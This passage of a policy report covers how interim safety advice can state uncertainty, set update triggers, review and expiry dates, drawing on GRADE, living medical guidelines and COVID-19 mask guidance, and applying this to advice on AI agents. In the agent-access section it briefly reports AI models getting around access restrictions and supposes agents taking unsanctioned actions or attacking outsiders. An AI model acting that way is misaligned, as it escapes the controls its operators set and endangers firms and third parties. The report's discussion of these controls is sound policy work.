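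A simple safeguard would be to name the exception beside the recommendation. None of the Irish guidelines did so, so Chong and colleagues had to work out afterwards which exception, if any, might apply. A panel that must write "possible catastrophic harm" next to its advice has to ask whether the harm would be catastrophic, and readers can challenge its answer.

### Fixed words for probability and confidence

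GRADE rates certainty about an action's effects, but intelligence analysts and climate scientists more often have to describe how likely an event is. In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

US intelligence agencies now use a 2015 directive that assigns fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55 to 80 per cent), "very likely" (80 to 95) and "almost certain" (95 to 99). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses different ranges for "likely" (66 to 100 per cent), "very likely" (90 to 100) and "virtually certain" (99 to 100). An event with a 60 per cent chance is therefore "likely" under the US directive but not on the IPCC scale. Any safety body that adopts these words needs to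 print its own ranges beside them.

Both systems also distinguish probability from confidence. IPCC authors choose one of five confidence levels based on the quality and amount of evidence and how far experts agree. The American directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. The CIA's public statement on the origin of COVID-19 in January 2025 came close to combining them this way. The agency judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one, and a hurried reader could easily remember only the probability or only the confidence level.

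Fixed terms for probability do not help much if readers don't know the scale. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed IPCC sentences containing such terms to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities they meant. People tended to give figures closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

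Ordinary adjectives without a scale are even less reliable. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO cited "limited data" from patients with other viral infections, such as MERS, when it warned that breathing support through a mask often fails. In the guidelines that Dagens and colleagues collected, an Italian medical society that referred to WHO's advice wrote of "strong evidence" of worse outcomes in COVID-19 itself. The society may have had its own data, but its readers could not tell.

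Status words such as "interim", "draft" and "version 1.0", which AI bodies used in 2026, describe the stage a document has reached. At WHO, as Norris explains, "interim" also commits the organisation to updating the advice, but it does not indicate how certain the evidence is. Interim advice can rest on excellent evidence, for instance when a better drug is about to become available, and a settled guideline can contain recommendations that are little more than guesses.

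| Label | What a reader learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty of the evidence and strength of the advice | How soon the advice may change |
| IPCC terms | Probability of an outcome and confidence in the finding | What to do |
| US intelligence terms | Probability of an event, sometimes with confidence | What to do |
| "Interim" | The issuer expects to replace the advice | Certainty and strength |
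| "Draft" | The issuer wants comments | Whether to act in the meantime |
| "Version 1.0" | Another version may follow | Certainty, strength and whether the issuer considers the text finished |

For interim guidance, a status word and a GRADE-style label work best together. Probability words are useful for describing the danger itself, but a safety body that cannot defend even a rough probability range should say so rather than choose a word that implies one.

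### What admitting uncertainty does to readers

Telling people that a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in it and in its source in five experiments with 5,780 people, which Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in PNAS in 2020. Officials often worry that people will stop trusting or following advice if its issuer admits doubt, and the experiments tested part of this fear. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and immigration, in one experiment through a real article on the BBC News website. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read a sentence warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly among those who read the verbal warning, possibly because a range shows how large the doubt is while a vague warning leaves readers to imagine it.

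These were facts, though, not advice. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) came closer to a safety body's situation. In two experiments, they showed 2,140 Americans an infographic on how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. People who were told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less (d = 0.25) and thought eye protection less effective (d = 0.19) than people who saw no rating. In one of the experiments, they were also less willing to wear it (d = 0.18).

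Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random person from the "low" group would trust the information less than a random person from the other group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect.

People who saw no rating responded much like those who read that the evidence was "high" quality, which may be the most important result. So leaving out the label misleads readers when the evidence is weak. The labels in these experiments rated only the evidence, so it is unclear whether a separate statement that the advice is firm would have restored people's willingness to follow it.

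Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (PNAS, 2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring information about a COVID-19 vaccine or open information about its good or bad features. Open information about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

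Acceptance can fall for good reason. If a vaccine has serious drawbacks, some people who learn of them will refuse it, just as GRADE expects some patients to turn down a conditional recommendation. But it is a loss when people ignore strong advice because they have mistaken weak evidence for weak advice.

A message can also win support while lowering trust. In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive messages with balanced ones in two British experiments. Readers of the persuasive message supported nuclear power more, even though they rated the information as less trustworthy. For COVID-19 vaccines, the two versions produced similar trust and similar intentions to get vaccinated. A body that measured only immediate support would have chosen the persuasive message about nuclear power and missed the damage to its credibility.

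Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then gave them conflicting information. Among people who had read the certain version, trust and intention to get vaccinated fell more. Both effects had a d of 0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), so the true effects could be quite small or moderately large.

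The small immediate drawback of honesty about uncertainty is reasonably well established in these studies, at least for low-quality ratings, but the later benefit is less certain. Batteux and colleagues simulated the passage of time within an online experiment, and Petersen and colleagues measured trust right after people had read the message, so neither experiment followed people through months of real advice. A safety body still has good reason to state its uncertainty, because readers who see no label may assume that the evidence is strong, but it should not count on a large gain in trust.

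The source of the uncertainty may matter as well. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, whereas numerical ranges usually did no harm and sometimes helped. This is a problem for AI safety bodies, whose uncertainty often comes from such disagreement. They could reduce the damage by explaining what the experts disagree about and which precautions both sides would accept.

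### A recommendation on AI agents, relabelled

The six cyber security agencies did not rate the evidence behind their May 2026 advice never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access. A GRADE-style rating would start at low, because the evidence comes mainly from practical experience in computer security rather than randomised trials. Restricting access can have a very large effect, since a program cannot delete files it cannot open, and this might justify raising the rating one level. But the experience comes from ordinary software and human staff, and agents may find ways around restrictions, as OpenAI's models did in July. This indirectness would lower the rating one level, back to low, though a stricter panel might rate the evidence very low.

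Either rating could support strong advice under the exception for possible catastrophic harm, provided that firms lose little by following it. Firms lose little by withholding access an agent does not need, but an agent that backs up every system in a company cannot do its job without broad access. The strong label therefore fits only advice against unnecessary access, which is narrower than what the agencies recommended. Advice against broad access that a task requires should be conditional.

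| Part of the label | Text |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Organisations should give an AI agent only the access that its current task needs. |
| Strength | Strong: nearly every organisation should do this. |
| Certainty | Low: restricting access may reduce the damage when an agent goes wrong. |
| Reason | Experience with other software supports the precaution. It usually costs little, and an agent with unnecessary access could cause ruinous damage. |
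| What would change it | The issuer will weaken the advice if records from many ordinary deployments show little benefit or a high cost. It will add further precautions if new models repeatedly get around access limits. |

The recommendation comes before the ratings because some readers only want to know what to do. The manager of a small letting agency that uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails, for example, will probably read the first row and stop. Readers who skip the ratings can still tell how firm the advice is from its verb. *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* uses "clinicians should" for strong recommendations and "clinicians can consider" for conditional ones.

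The label works less well in two other ways. The manager has to work out what "only the access that its current task needs" means, and if she does read as far as "low", she may decide that the precaution is optional. Schneider and colleagues' results suggest this is a real danger. A short version for her could read: "You should switch off any access your agent does not need. If it only answers emails, it should not be able to open payroll or bank accounts. Do this now, even though the evidence on AI agents is limited, because it takes little effort and a mistake could ruin your business."

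She can act on those sentences without learning what GRADE is. The full label should still appear underneath, because whoever sets up the firm's systems needs to know what might change the advice before building anything around it.

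## How living guidelines update, replace and end advice

The relabelled recommendation on AI agents lists findings that would change it, but somebody has to look for those findings and act on them. In medicine, a growing number of organisations give this job to a permanent team that maintains a living guideline. According to the Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022), a guideline counts as living if at least one of its recommendations is living, but its developers must tell readers which recommendations are living and how often they plan to update them. A rapid guideline can also be living.

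### Choosing what to watch

Keeping every recommendation under continual review takes a lot of resources, and many do not need it. *Living evidence and guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), gives three criteria for choosing which ones to review this way. The decision should be a high priority, the strength or direction of the advice should be uncertain, and relevant new information should be likely to appear soon.

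*Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations* (Vogel, Dowswell and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two WHO recommendations for pregnant women. WHO updated its advice on calcium supplements four times in ten years. Its advice on magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in women with pre-eclampsia, is just as important, but WHO considers the benefits and harms settled by a trial of more than 10,000 women, which would be unethical to repeat.

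Budgets also limit how many recommendations can be kept living. Loveys, Babl and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline*, asked specialists to rank 38 recommendations on a common chest infection in infants. The project could afford to keep only four to six living. After two rounds of voting, four had enough support, 27 had been ruled out and the specialists still disagreed about seven. By similar reasoning, a safety body could leave its advice on tested backups unchanged and concentrate its updates on whether human approval stops agents from doing harm.

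### Daily searches and a standing panel

Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce published its first guideline on 3 April 2020, less than two weeks after it started work. All nine recommendations rested on expert consensus. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) describes how the taskforce then tracked new evidence. Every weekday morning, an information specialist scanned new papers from medical databases, preprint servers and the main journals, and sent the evidence team a summary. The team met at 9.30 to decide which studies needed attention. When a large British trial released its results on hydroxychloroquine on 15 July 2020, the taskforce mentioned them in the guideline version it published the next day, before its panel had formally considered them.

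This searching took only about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021, and most of the work came afterwards. Evidence staff appraised each important study and drafted a change, a panel of clinicians reviewed the draft, a leadership group approved it, and a committee representing the member organisations endorsed it. The taskforce repeated this cycle every week or fortnight (Homer, Roach and colleagues, 2022, *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*). By August 2020 it had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, seven panels and more than 200 contributors (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022, *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*). Contributors described the weekly pace as "superb", "relentless" and "onerous".

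A standing panel saves the time needed to recruit experts for every update, and it may also make decisions easier. In *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, Cheyne, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) observe, from experience rather than an experiment, that panel members are more willing to make a recommendation on uncertain evidence if they know they can revisit it within weeks or months. This is also a reason for caution, because a panel may publish a guess that it expects to revisit and then lose its funding before it can.

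Few subjects need daily searches. Australia's Stroke Foundation at first searched monthly for its living guideline, but by 2023 it searched every three months. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, asked 33 of the foundation's experts about topics they had worked on. The experts wanted continual updating in 86 per cent of their assessments but monthly searches in only 5 per cent, and they most often chose a yearly interval. Most new evidence confirmed the existing advice. The foundation had added new studies to 40 of the 44 topics assessed but had changed its recommendations on only 16 by the time the article appeared.

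### Deciding when new evidence matters

If most studies change nothing, a team that reopens a recommendation for each one will waste much of its time. The developers therefore agree on update triggers before they know which studies will appear, so that they don't reopen a question only when they like the new result. The first four triggers below come from the Australian handbook, and the last comes from NICE, England's guideline body.

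| Trigger | When the developers reconsider the advice |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | New studies reach a set number of participants or events |
| Precision | New data would move the range of likely effects across the threshold for a decision |
| Certainty | The GRADE rating would change, for example from low to moderate |
| Size of effect | A benefit or harm reaches an agreed size, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients |
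| Outside events | A regulator issues a safety warning, the law changes or the disease becomes more or less severe |

Studies that don't meet a trigger for an update go on a surveillance list until more data arrive. NHMRC advises guideline developers to tell readers about these studies so that readers don't think the team has overlooked them.

The Australian taskforce changed its thresholds as the evidence grew. It first accepted almost any study that compared treatments, then concentrated on randomised trials, and from July 2021 sorted its recommendations into high, medium and low priority for updating. *Living methods for living guidelines* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024) describes outside pressure to accept weaker, observational studies for some recommendations but not others. The taskforce could resist because it had published its methods. AI safety bodies may need to publish theirs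 too, since companies will probably press them to act on favourable findings and wait for more data on unfavourable ones.

### Version numbers and retirement

Readers of a living guideline need to know which version they have and what has changed. The consortium recommends a changelog and software-style version numbers. Developers change the whole number when they add a recommendation or alter the strength or direction of an existing one. They change the decimal when they correct wording or add a study that doesn't alter the advice. A reader who sees version 2.3 replace version 2.2 can therefore keep following the same advice.

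The taskforce published the 74th version of its guideline in May 2023, with more than 200 recommendations. (White and colleagues count over 130 updates, perhaps because they include smaller changes.) The Australian government had stopped funding the guideline at the end of 2022, and the evidence team had shrunk by two-thirds. The taskforce retired the guideline in August 2023. People were still catching COVID-19, so the budget was at least as much the reason as the evidence.

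Retired advice stays online and can look current. The consortium therefore wants developers to say clearly that a guideline is no longer living, when it was living, and how they will update it after that, if at all. Ordinary guidelines have the same problem. *Time for an Update* found no up-to-date, evidence-based guideline for most of Australia's high-priority conditions.

### How long advice lasts

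NICE kept 26 guidelines on COVID-19 under continuous surveillance, with weekly searches. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long each of the guidelines' 1,182 recommendations lasted before NICE updated or withdrew it. The median was 739 days. An earlier study had put the median life of a whole NICE guideline at about five years.

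The average rate of change was 0.0015463 per recommendation per day. The study's actual figures are very different from what this rate would produce if every recommendation had faced the same chance of change every day. In that case, the share unchanged after *t* days would have been e^(−0.0015463*t*), and half would have changed after 448 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.0015463).

| Share of recommendations updated or withdrawn | Expected at a constant rate | Observed |
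|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 186 days | 332 days |
| One half | 448 days | 739 days |
| Three quarters | 897 days | 781 days |

Changes started slowly, but a quarter of the recommendations ended between day 739 and day 781. The most likely explanation is that NICE withdrew whole guidelines at once. More than half of the recommendations covered how to organise services, and McFarlane and colleagues note that withdrawals were common among these. Guidelines from March 2020 would have been about two years old in the spring of 2022. The median of 739 days therefore probably reflects when NICE withdrew its early pandemic advice more than how fast the evidence changed.

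Recommendations on drugs had a median life of 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments. A quarter of the drug recommendations lasted 161 days or less. A yearly review would have come too late for more than half of the drug recommendations, but before nearly three-quarters of the others had changed. A single review date therefore suits few of the recommendations in a guideline, and an issuer would do better to set a separate date for each important one.

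Triggers cannot replace review dates altogether. Of the 1,182 recommendations, 1,074 rested on the consensus of a committee, with no studies cited. These lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 for recommendations based on quantitative studies. Among recommendations on treatments, the gap was smaller but in the same direction (354 days against 205). The consensus recommendations may have lasted longer because nobody was doing the research that could have proved the committees wrong, so the gap does not show that consensus is more reliable. Without such research, a search for new studies would never have triggered a review. Much of the advice on AI agents also rests on expert judgment, and a review date at least means that somebody will reread it.

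Updating guidance takes time even when the update is triggered promptly. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish a change after deciding to update, even though it had weekly searches, a panel on call and data from other organisations to reuse.

These results come from one organisation and one unusual disease. The researchers also counted each updated version as a new recommendation, and counted a fresh evidence review as a major change even if the advice stayed the same. The study therefore measures how often NICE had to act, which is useful for planning staff, rather than how often it had been wrong.

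### Planning for change in public policy

Policy analysts developed similar methods for decisions that last for decades. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed that governments write the conditions for changing a policy into the policy itself. Planners list the assumptions that could fail. For each one they choose a *signpost*, the information they will monitor, and a *trigger*, the value of the signpost at which they will act. They also decide the response in advance, which may be a small correction, or a complete reassessment if the original reasoning no longer holds.

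The six agencies' advice to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks could have included such a plan. The signpost might be the rate of unsanctioned actions in monitored workplaces. The agencies could promise to relax the advice if the rate stayed below, say, one in 100,000 tasks for six months, and to tighten it if an agent attacked an outsider with all its safeguards on. Firms would also have a reason to report their results, because good results could free them from a restriction.

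In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added a way to plan which policy should follow when the current one stops working. Using fresh water supply in a Dutch lake region as their example, they mapped policy options like the lines of a metro system. Each line ends at a *tipping point*, the condition under which that option no longer meets its goal, and planners have to switch to another option before then. The date of the tipping point depends on how the climate changes, but planners can identify the condition itself in advance. They also need to know how long the next option takes to prepare. If formal guidance takes six months to agree, the trigger for starting work on it has to come at least six months before the interim advice fails.

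A trigger also needs data. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) reserved the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that both revise their rules in the light of new knowledge and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found few such programmes in American health, safety and environmental regulation. In one of the best known, the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality limits every five years with advice from independent scientists. The agency has often missed the deadline and campaigners have had to sue to get a review, but without the deadline they would have had no case.

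### Rules that outlive their reason

In August 2006, British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Governments banned almost all liquids from hand luggage, then within months allowed containers of up to 100 millilitres. This limit was supposed to last until scanners could distinguish explosives from harmless liquids. The UK told its main airports to install such scanners by June 2024, but several missed the deadline. That year, British and European authorities restored the limit at some airports that had dropped it, because the new equipment needed more work. Edinburgh and Birmingham airports lifted it in July 2025, almost 19 years after the plot.

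In the same month, the United States stopped making nearly all passengers take their shoes off at airport security. It had introduced the rule in 2006, after a passenger tried to set off explosives in his shoes in December 2001. The government credited better screening technology for the change. Many other countries had never made all passengers remove their shoes, so American officials had a comparison available for years.

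Incentives probably explain much of the delay. An official who lifts a precaution may get the blame for the next attack, while nobody in particular gets the blame for long queues. Critics also couldn't prove the rules were needless by pointing to the lack of attacks, since the rules might have prevented them. Anyone who wants to keep a precaution against AI agents for ever can make the same argument. An issuer can avoid it by tying the end of the advice to something other than an absence of harm, such as the arrival of a tested alternative. The liquids limit had roughly that kind of condition but still lasted almost two decades, because no authority was bound to deliver the scanners by a firm date.

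### How voluntary advice hardens

Unlike the airport rules, the NCSC's advice on agents is voluntary, but it can become almost as binding once other people rely on it. Suppose a hospital group copies the August text into a three-year contract with a software supplier. If the NCSC replaces the text next spring, the supplier must still follow the old version until both sides agree to amend the contract.

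Liability has a similar effect. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published guidance can be evidence of what that means. A firm that ignored the guidance would not automatically lose, but its insurers and lawyers have good reason to treat the guidance as a minimum. The court would normally look at the advice available at the time of the accident, so issuers have a practical reason to keep every old version online, with its dates and a clear notice that it is out of date.

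Some laws refer to guidance directly. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe, large-scale risks. A company that declines to sign must prove its compliance in some other way, so the code has some force even though signing is voluntary.

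The AI Act says that the EU AI Office should encourage and facilitate reviews of the code as appropriate, but it sets no date. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies could plan ahead, and emergency updates only in very rare cases. Companies that sign the code must reassess their own safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if something like a serious incident casts doubt on them. This combination of a fixed date and an earlier trigger is a good model for interim guidance. When companies update a framework, they must also give the AI Office access to the new version, including a dated, numbered record of how and why it changed.

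The experts also gave the AI Act's training threshold as an example of a number that may become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and the experts wrote their chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, but until it does, the law may apply to many models that are far from the most advanced.

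California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can make voluntary advice binding, though less directly. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. A developer that wrote the American practices of October 2026 into its framework could therefore face a penalty for ignoring advice that NIST, NSA and CISA call voluntary. The developer could later remove those practices, because SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year and lets them make changes if they publish the changes and their reasons.

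In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see California's SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later policies will need. They also expect the state's early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, to shape how it manages AI risk for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so a poor choice could spread before anyone has time to test it.

Legislators and buyers can reduce lock-in by referring to the "latest version" of a document instead of a dated one. Texas did this in its 2025 AI law, which gives some companies a defence if they substantially follow the most recent version of a NIST framework. But a body such as NIST can then change people's legal position by editing its advice, without a legislative vote. For interim guidance, a reasonable compromise is to refer to the latest version and give firms a fixed period, perhaps three months,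 to adopt each major change.

### Expiry dates and the cost of change

An expiry date is the strongest protection against advice that nobody remembers to end, but sound advice will also lapse if the issuer is too short of staff to renew it when the date arrives.

| Device | If the issuer does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The advice stays in force | Firms keep paying for outdated precautions |
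| Expiry date | The advice lapses | Firms drop precautions they still need |
| Update trigger | The advice stays in force | Nobody notices a change that the trigger does not cover |

Whether advice should have a review date or an expiry date depends on whether it would be worse to keep outdated advice or to lose useful advice. Keeping a log of an agent's actions costs little, so a review date is enough, and it hardly matters if that advice stays in force for an extra year. Confining agents to low-risk work could cost firms a great deal, so that advice should have an expiry date, which makes the agencies that recommend it justify it again at regular intervals. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that they will think seriously about renewal, however. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, later made most of them permanent, and renewed the others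 repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020.

A rough calculation shows how often to review advice. Suppose advice has a chance *r* of becoming outdated each month, outdated advice costs firms *s* a month until the next review, and each review costs *R*. With a review every *T* months, advice that becomes outdated does so about halfway through the interval on average, so the monthly cost is roughly *R*/*T* + *rsT*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*rs*).

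NICE's overall rate of change was about 0.047 a month. At that rate, if *R* is 2 and *s* is 5, in arbitrary units, the best interval is about four months. If advice became outdated four times as fast, as might happen with AI models that developers replace every few months, the best interval would only halve, to about two months.

An issuer can review its advice every two months but change it seldom, so that firms don't have to rewrite their procedures after each review. The Stroke Foundation's searches usually led to no change in its recommendations. Cheyne and colleagues warn against updating guidelines faster than a health system can respond, since hospitals need time to alter their own protocols. An issuer of AI guidance could save minor corrections for one release every six months and publish immediately only when waiting would be dangerous.

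Some evidence suggests that readers tolerate updates. Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, found that 69 per cent of the users who answered their survey trusted the living stroke guideline more than the earlier fixed versions. But only about 1 per cent of the people on the mailing list replied, and they were probably the keenest readers. They were also mostly health professionals, who can change how they treat the next patient more easily than a company can replace a system it has already bought.

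The least disruptive arrangement for the NCSC's August advice might have been to review it every two months, let any costly restriction expire after six months, and announce a month before expiry whether the restriction would be renewed. A firm could then have planned its spending around the expiry date of 20 February 2027, and the NCSC would have had to decide by 20 January whether the restriction was still worth its cost.

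## Advice on masks and airborne spread during COVID-19

WHO updated its guidance on masks 21 times between January 2020 and October 2023. Each time, it said it would revise the advice when new information arrived, as Ford, Hurwitz and colleagues recount in *Evolution of WHO COVID-19 mask guidelines amid intense demands for rapid advice* (2024). American health officials changed their advice too. By October 2020, President Trump was using the change to discredit Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, according to NY1's *Fauci says he's not surprised Trump contracted coronavirus* (2020). Whether the officials deserved the criticism depends on what they knew at the time and how they worded their advice.

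### How the advice on masks changed

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He added that masks were "NOT effective" in keeping the general public from catching the virus, but that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them (10News reproduced the full tweet). On 8 March Fauci told *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". The transcript in *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020) shows that he also thought a mask might block a droplet and did not object to people wearing one.

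On 19 March 2020, WHO similarly wrote in *Advice on the use of masks in the community, during home care* that healthy people did not need a medical mask, "as there is no evidence of its usefulness in protecting them". It did not recommend cloth masks "under any circumstances". Some governments had already decided otherwise. *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public* compared the countries and regions with the most cases and found that, as of 30 March, several in Asia and the Middle East recommended masks in public, while Austria was the only one elsewhere to do so.

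The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* cited recent studies that had found people spreading the virus before they had symptoms, or without ever developing them. The agency therefore recommended cloth coverings in places such as grocery shops, where people could not easily keep their distance. It still reserved surgical masks for health workers, along with N95 respirators, which fit tightly and filter out at least 95 per cent of fine test particles. Adams had defended the old advice on television three days earlier, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. He then admitted that the guidance "has been confusing to the American people", according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*.

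WHO followed nine weeks later, on 5 June, when its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) recommended that governments encourage masks in specific settings, such as shops and public transport, wherever the virus was spreading in the community.

The next American changes depended on vaccination. On 13 May 2021 CDC announced that fully vaccinated people could go without masks in most places. On 27 July it asked them to wear masks again in indoor public places in areas with substantial or high transmission. The Delta variant had become dominant by then, and CDC had data from an outbreak in Massachusetts suggesting that vaccinated people could pass it on. The May decision was reasonable for the earlier variants, because the vaccines prevented most infections with them. But Delta was already causing a severe wave in India, so CDC could have said in May that it would update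 the advice if a variant spread among vaccinated people. Shops also had no easy way to tell who was vaccinated, so unvaccinated customers could take off their masks too.

### What WHO added to its guidance, and when

Ford and colleagues trace how WHO's methods improved while it was giving advice.

| Element | When WHO introduced it |
|---|---|
| Direct evidence from COVID-19 | April 2020, from observational studies |
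| Harms of wearing masks | April or June 2020 |
| Named panel | June 2020, with 33 members from 22 countries |
| Formal external peer review | August 2020 |
| Living systematic review | Commissioned in June 2020, used in the guidance from December |
| Living guideline | December 2021 |
| All 12 GRADE factors for making a recommendation | March 2022 |

(The date for harms is uncertain because Ford and colleagues give April in their summary table and June in their main text.)

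WHO therefore reversed its advice on public masks before its living review was ready and before anyone had completed a trial of masks against COVID-19. Many of the 21 updates extended earlier advice rather than reversing it. For example, WHO added advice for children in August 2020 and for people exercising that December. Even at the end, most of its recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. *Public health round-up* reported that by January 2023 WHO was recommending masks for anyone in a crowded, enclosed or poorly ventilated space.

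### The dispute over airborne spread

A separate argument was about how the virus travels. If people catch it mainly from large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, distance and clean hands should prevent most infections. If they inhale it in aerosols, particles small enough to stay in the air for hours, ventilation and the fit of a mask matter much more.

On 11 February 2020 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the virus airborne at a press conference. He then withdrew the term, calling it "the military word", and said he had meant droplets. On 28 March WHO tweeted, as a "fact check", that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) describes both episodes.

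A group of scientists wrote to WHO on 1 April, according to UN News' *WHO to issue new brief on airborne transmission* (2020). In July, 239 scientists from 32 countries argued in an open letter that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people release the virus in particles small enough to travel through a room (the figures come from *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*; Greenhalgh and colleagues count 238 scientists). In its 9 July reply, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), WHO acknowledged the aerosol studies but judged that nobody had demonstrated this kind of spread from ordinary breathing and speech.

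Most of the dates below come from *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). The last row comes from Ford and colleagues.

| Date | Body | Change of wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | CDC | Accepted airborne spread on its website, then removed the text three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promoted ventilation without explaining the change |
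| 30 April 2021 | WHO | Accepted that aerosols were important, without using the word "airborne" |
| 7 May 2021 | CDC | Accepted that inhaling aerosols was important |
| December 2021 | WHO | Stated on one web page that the virus spreads through the air at short and long range |
| 2024 | WHO consultation | Agreed on the terms "infectious respiratory particles" and "transmission through the air" |

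WHO took about 21 months to get from the tweet to the web page of December 2021. Jimenez and colleagues complain that neither agency publicised its changes through press conferences or large campaigns, so someone who remembered the tweet could easily have missed the correction. They are not neutral, since one of them, Lidia Morawska, led the open letter. Ford and several of his co-authors work for WHO, and they point out that its advice had included ventilation since January 2020. WHO's practical advice was better than its tweet, since the guidance of 19 March told households caring for a sick person to open windows and told everyone without symptoms to avoid enclosed, crowded spaces.

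### "No evidence" as a reason

Nobody had yet tested masks against the new virus, and WHO could have said so. The lack of evidence that masks protected healthy people did not show that they were useless, but Adams went further and told the public that they did not work. In June WHO still had no direct evidence on universal masking, but it recommended masks anyway, citing spread from people without symptoms, observational studies from several countries, people's preferences and the difficulty of physical distancing. WHO had advised first against masks and then in favour of them with the same gap in its evidence, which could not have settled the question either way.

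WHO's early guidance also drew partly on indirect evidence from a 2011 Cochrane review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. In that review, Tom Jefferson and colleagues found that masks were the most consistently helpful barrier, though largely in observational studies of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease.

In WHO's defence, the burden of proof in medicine normally falls on whoever recommends a treatment. Trials in American university residences had found no effect of masks on laboratory-confirmed flu. WHO also worried that people would touch their faces more or fail to wash their hands. These are reasonable grounds for not recommending masks, but they do not support the claim that masks are ineffective.

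In early March it would have been accurate to call spread without symptoms possible but of unknown importance. Officials have also argued that they did not know about it, and Dean Winslow, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, told FactCheck.org that in early March this "was just not known". That claim is too strong, because the studies that CDC cited in April included reports from Germany and China that journals had published in January and February. The reports were shaky, however, and the woman at the centre of the German one turned out to have had mild symptoms.

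A safety body could make the same mistake by saying there is "no evidence" of AI agents attacking outsiders in ordinary use. Readers would need to know whether anyone had looked for such attacks, and whether those looking would have noticed one.

### Supply and effectiveness in one sentence

Officials publicly acknowledged the mask shortage, although critics often allege that they hid it behind a false claim that masks did not work. Adams mentioned the shortage in his tweet, and when Fauci's interviewer asked about it, he replied, "Exactly, that's the point." But neither explained how far his advice depended on the shortage, so people could not tell whether they would have recommended masks if there had been plenty in the shops.

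The two arguments were compatible, though many people at the time thought they contradicted each other. A respirator can be valuable to a trained nurse who spends all day among infected patients and make little difference to a shopper. The shortage was also real, and panic buying could have led to the deaths of health workers. A commentator at the Cato Institute, an American think tank, nevertheless blamed Fauci's position on bad economics rather than uncertain science. Fauci defended it by citing the lack of evidence that masks worked.

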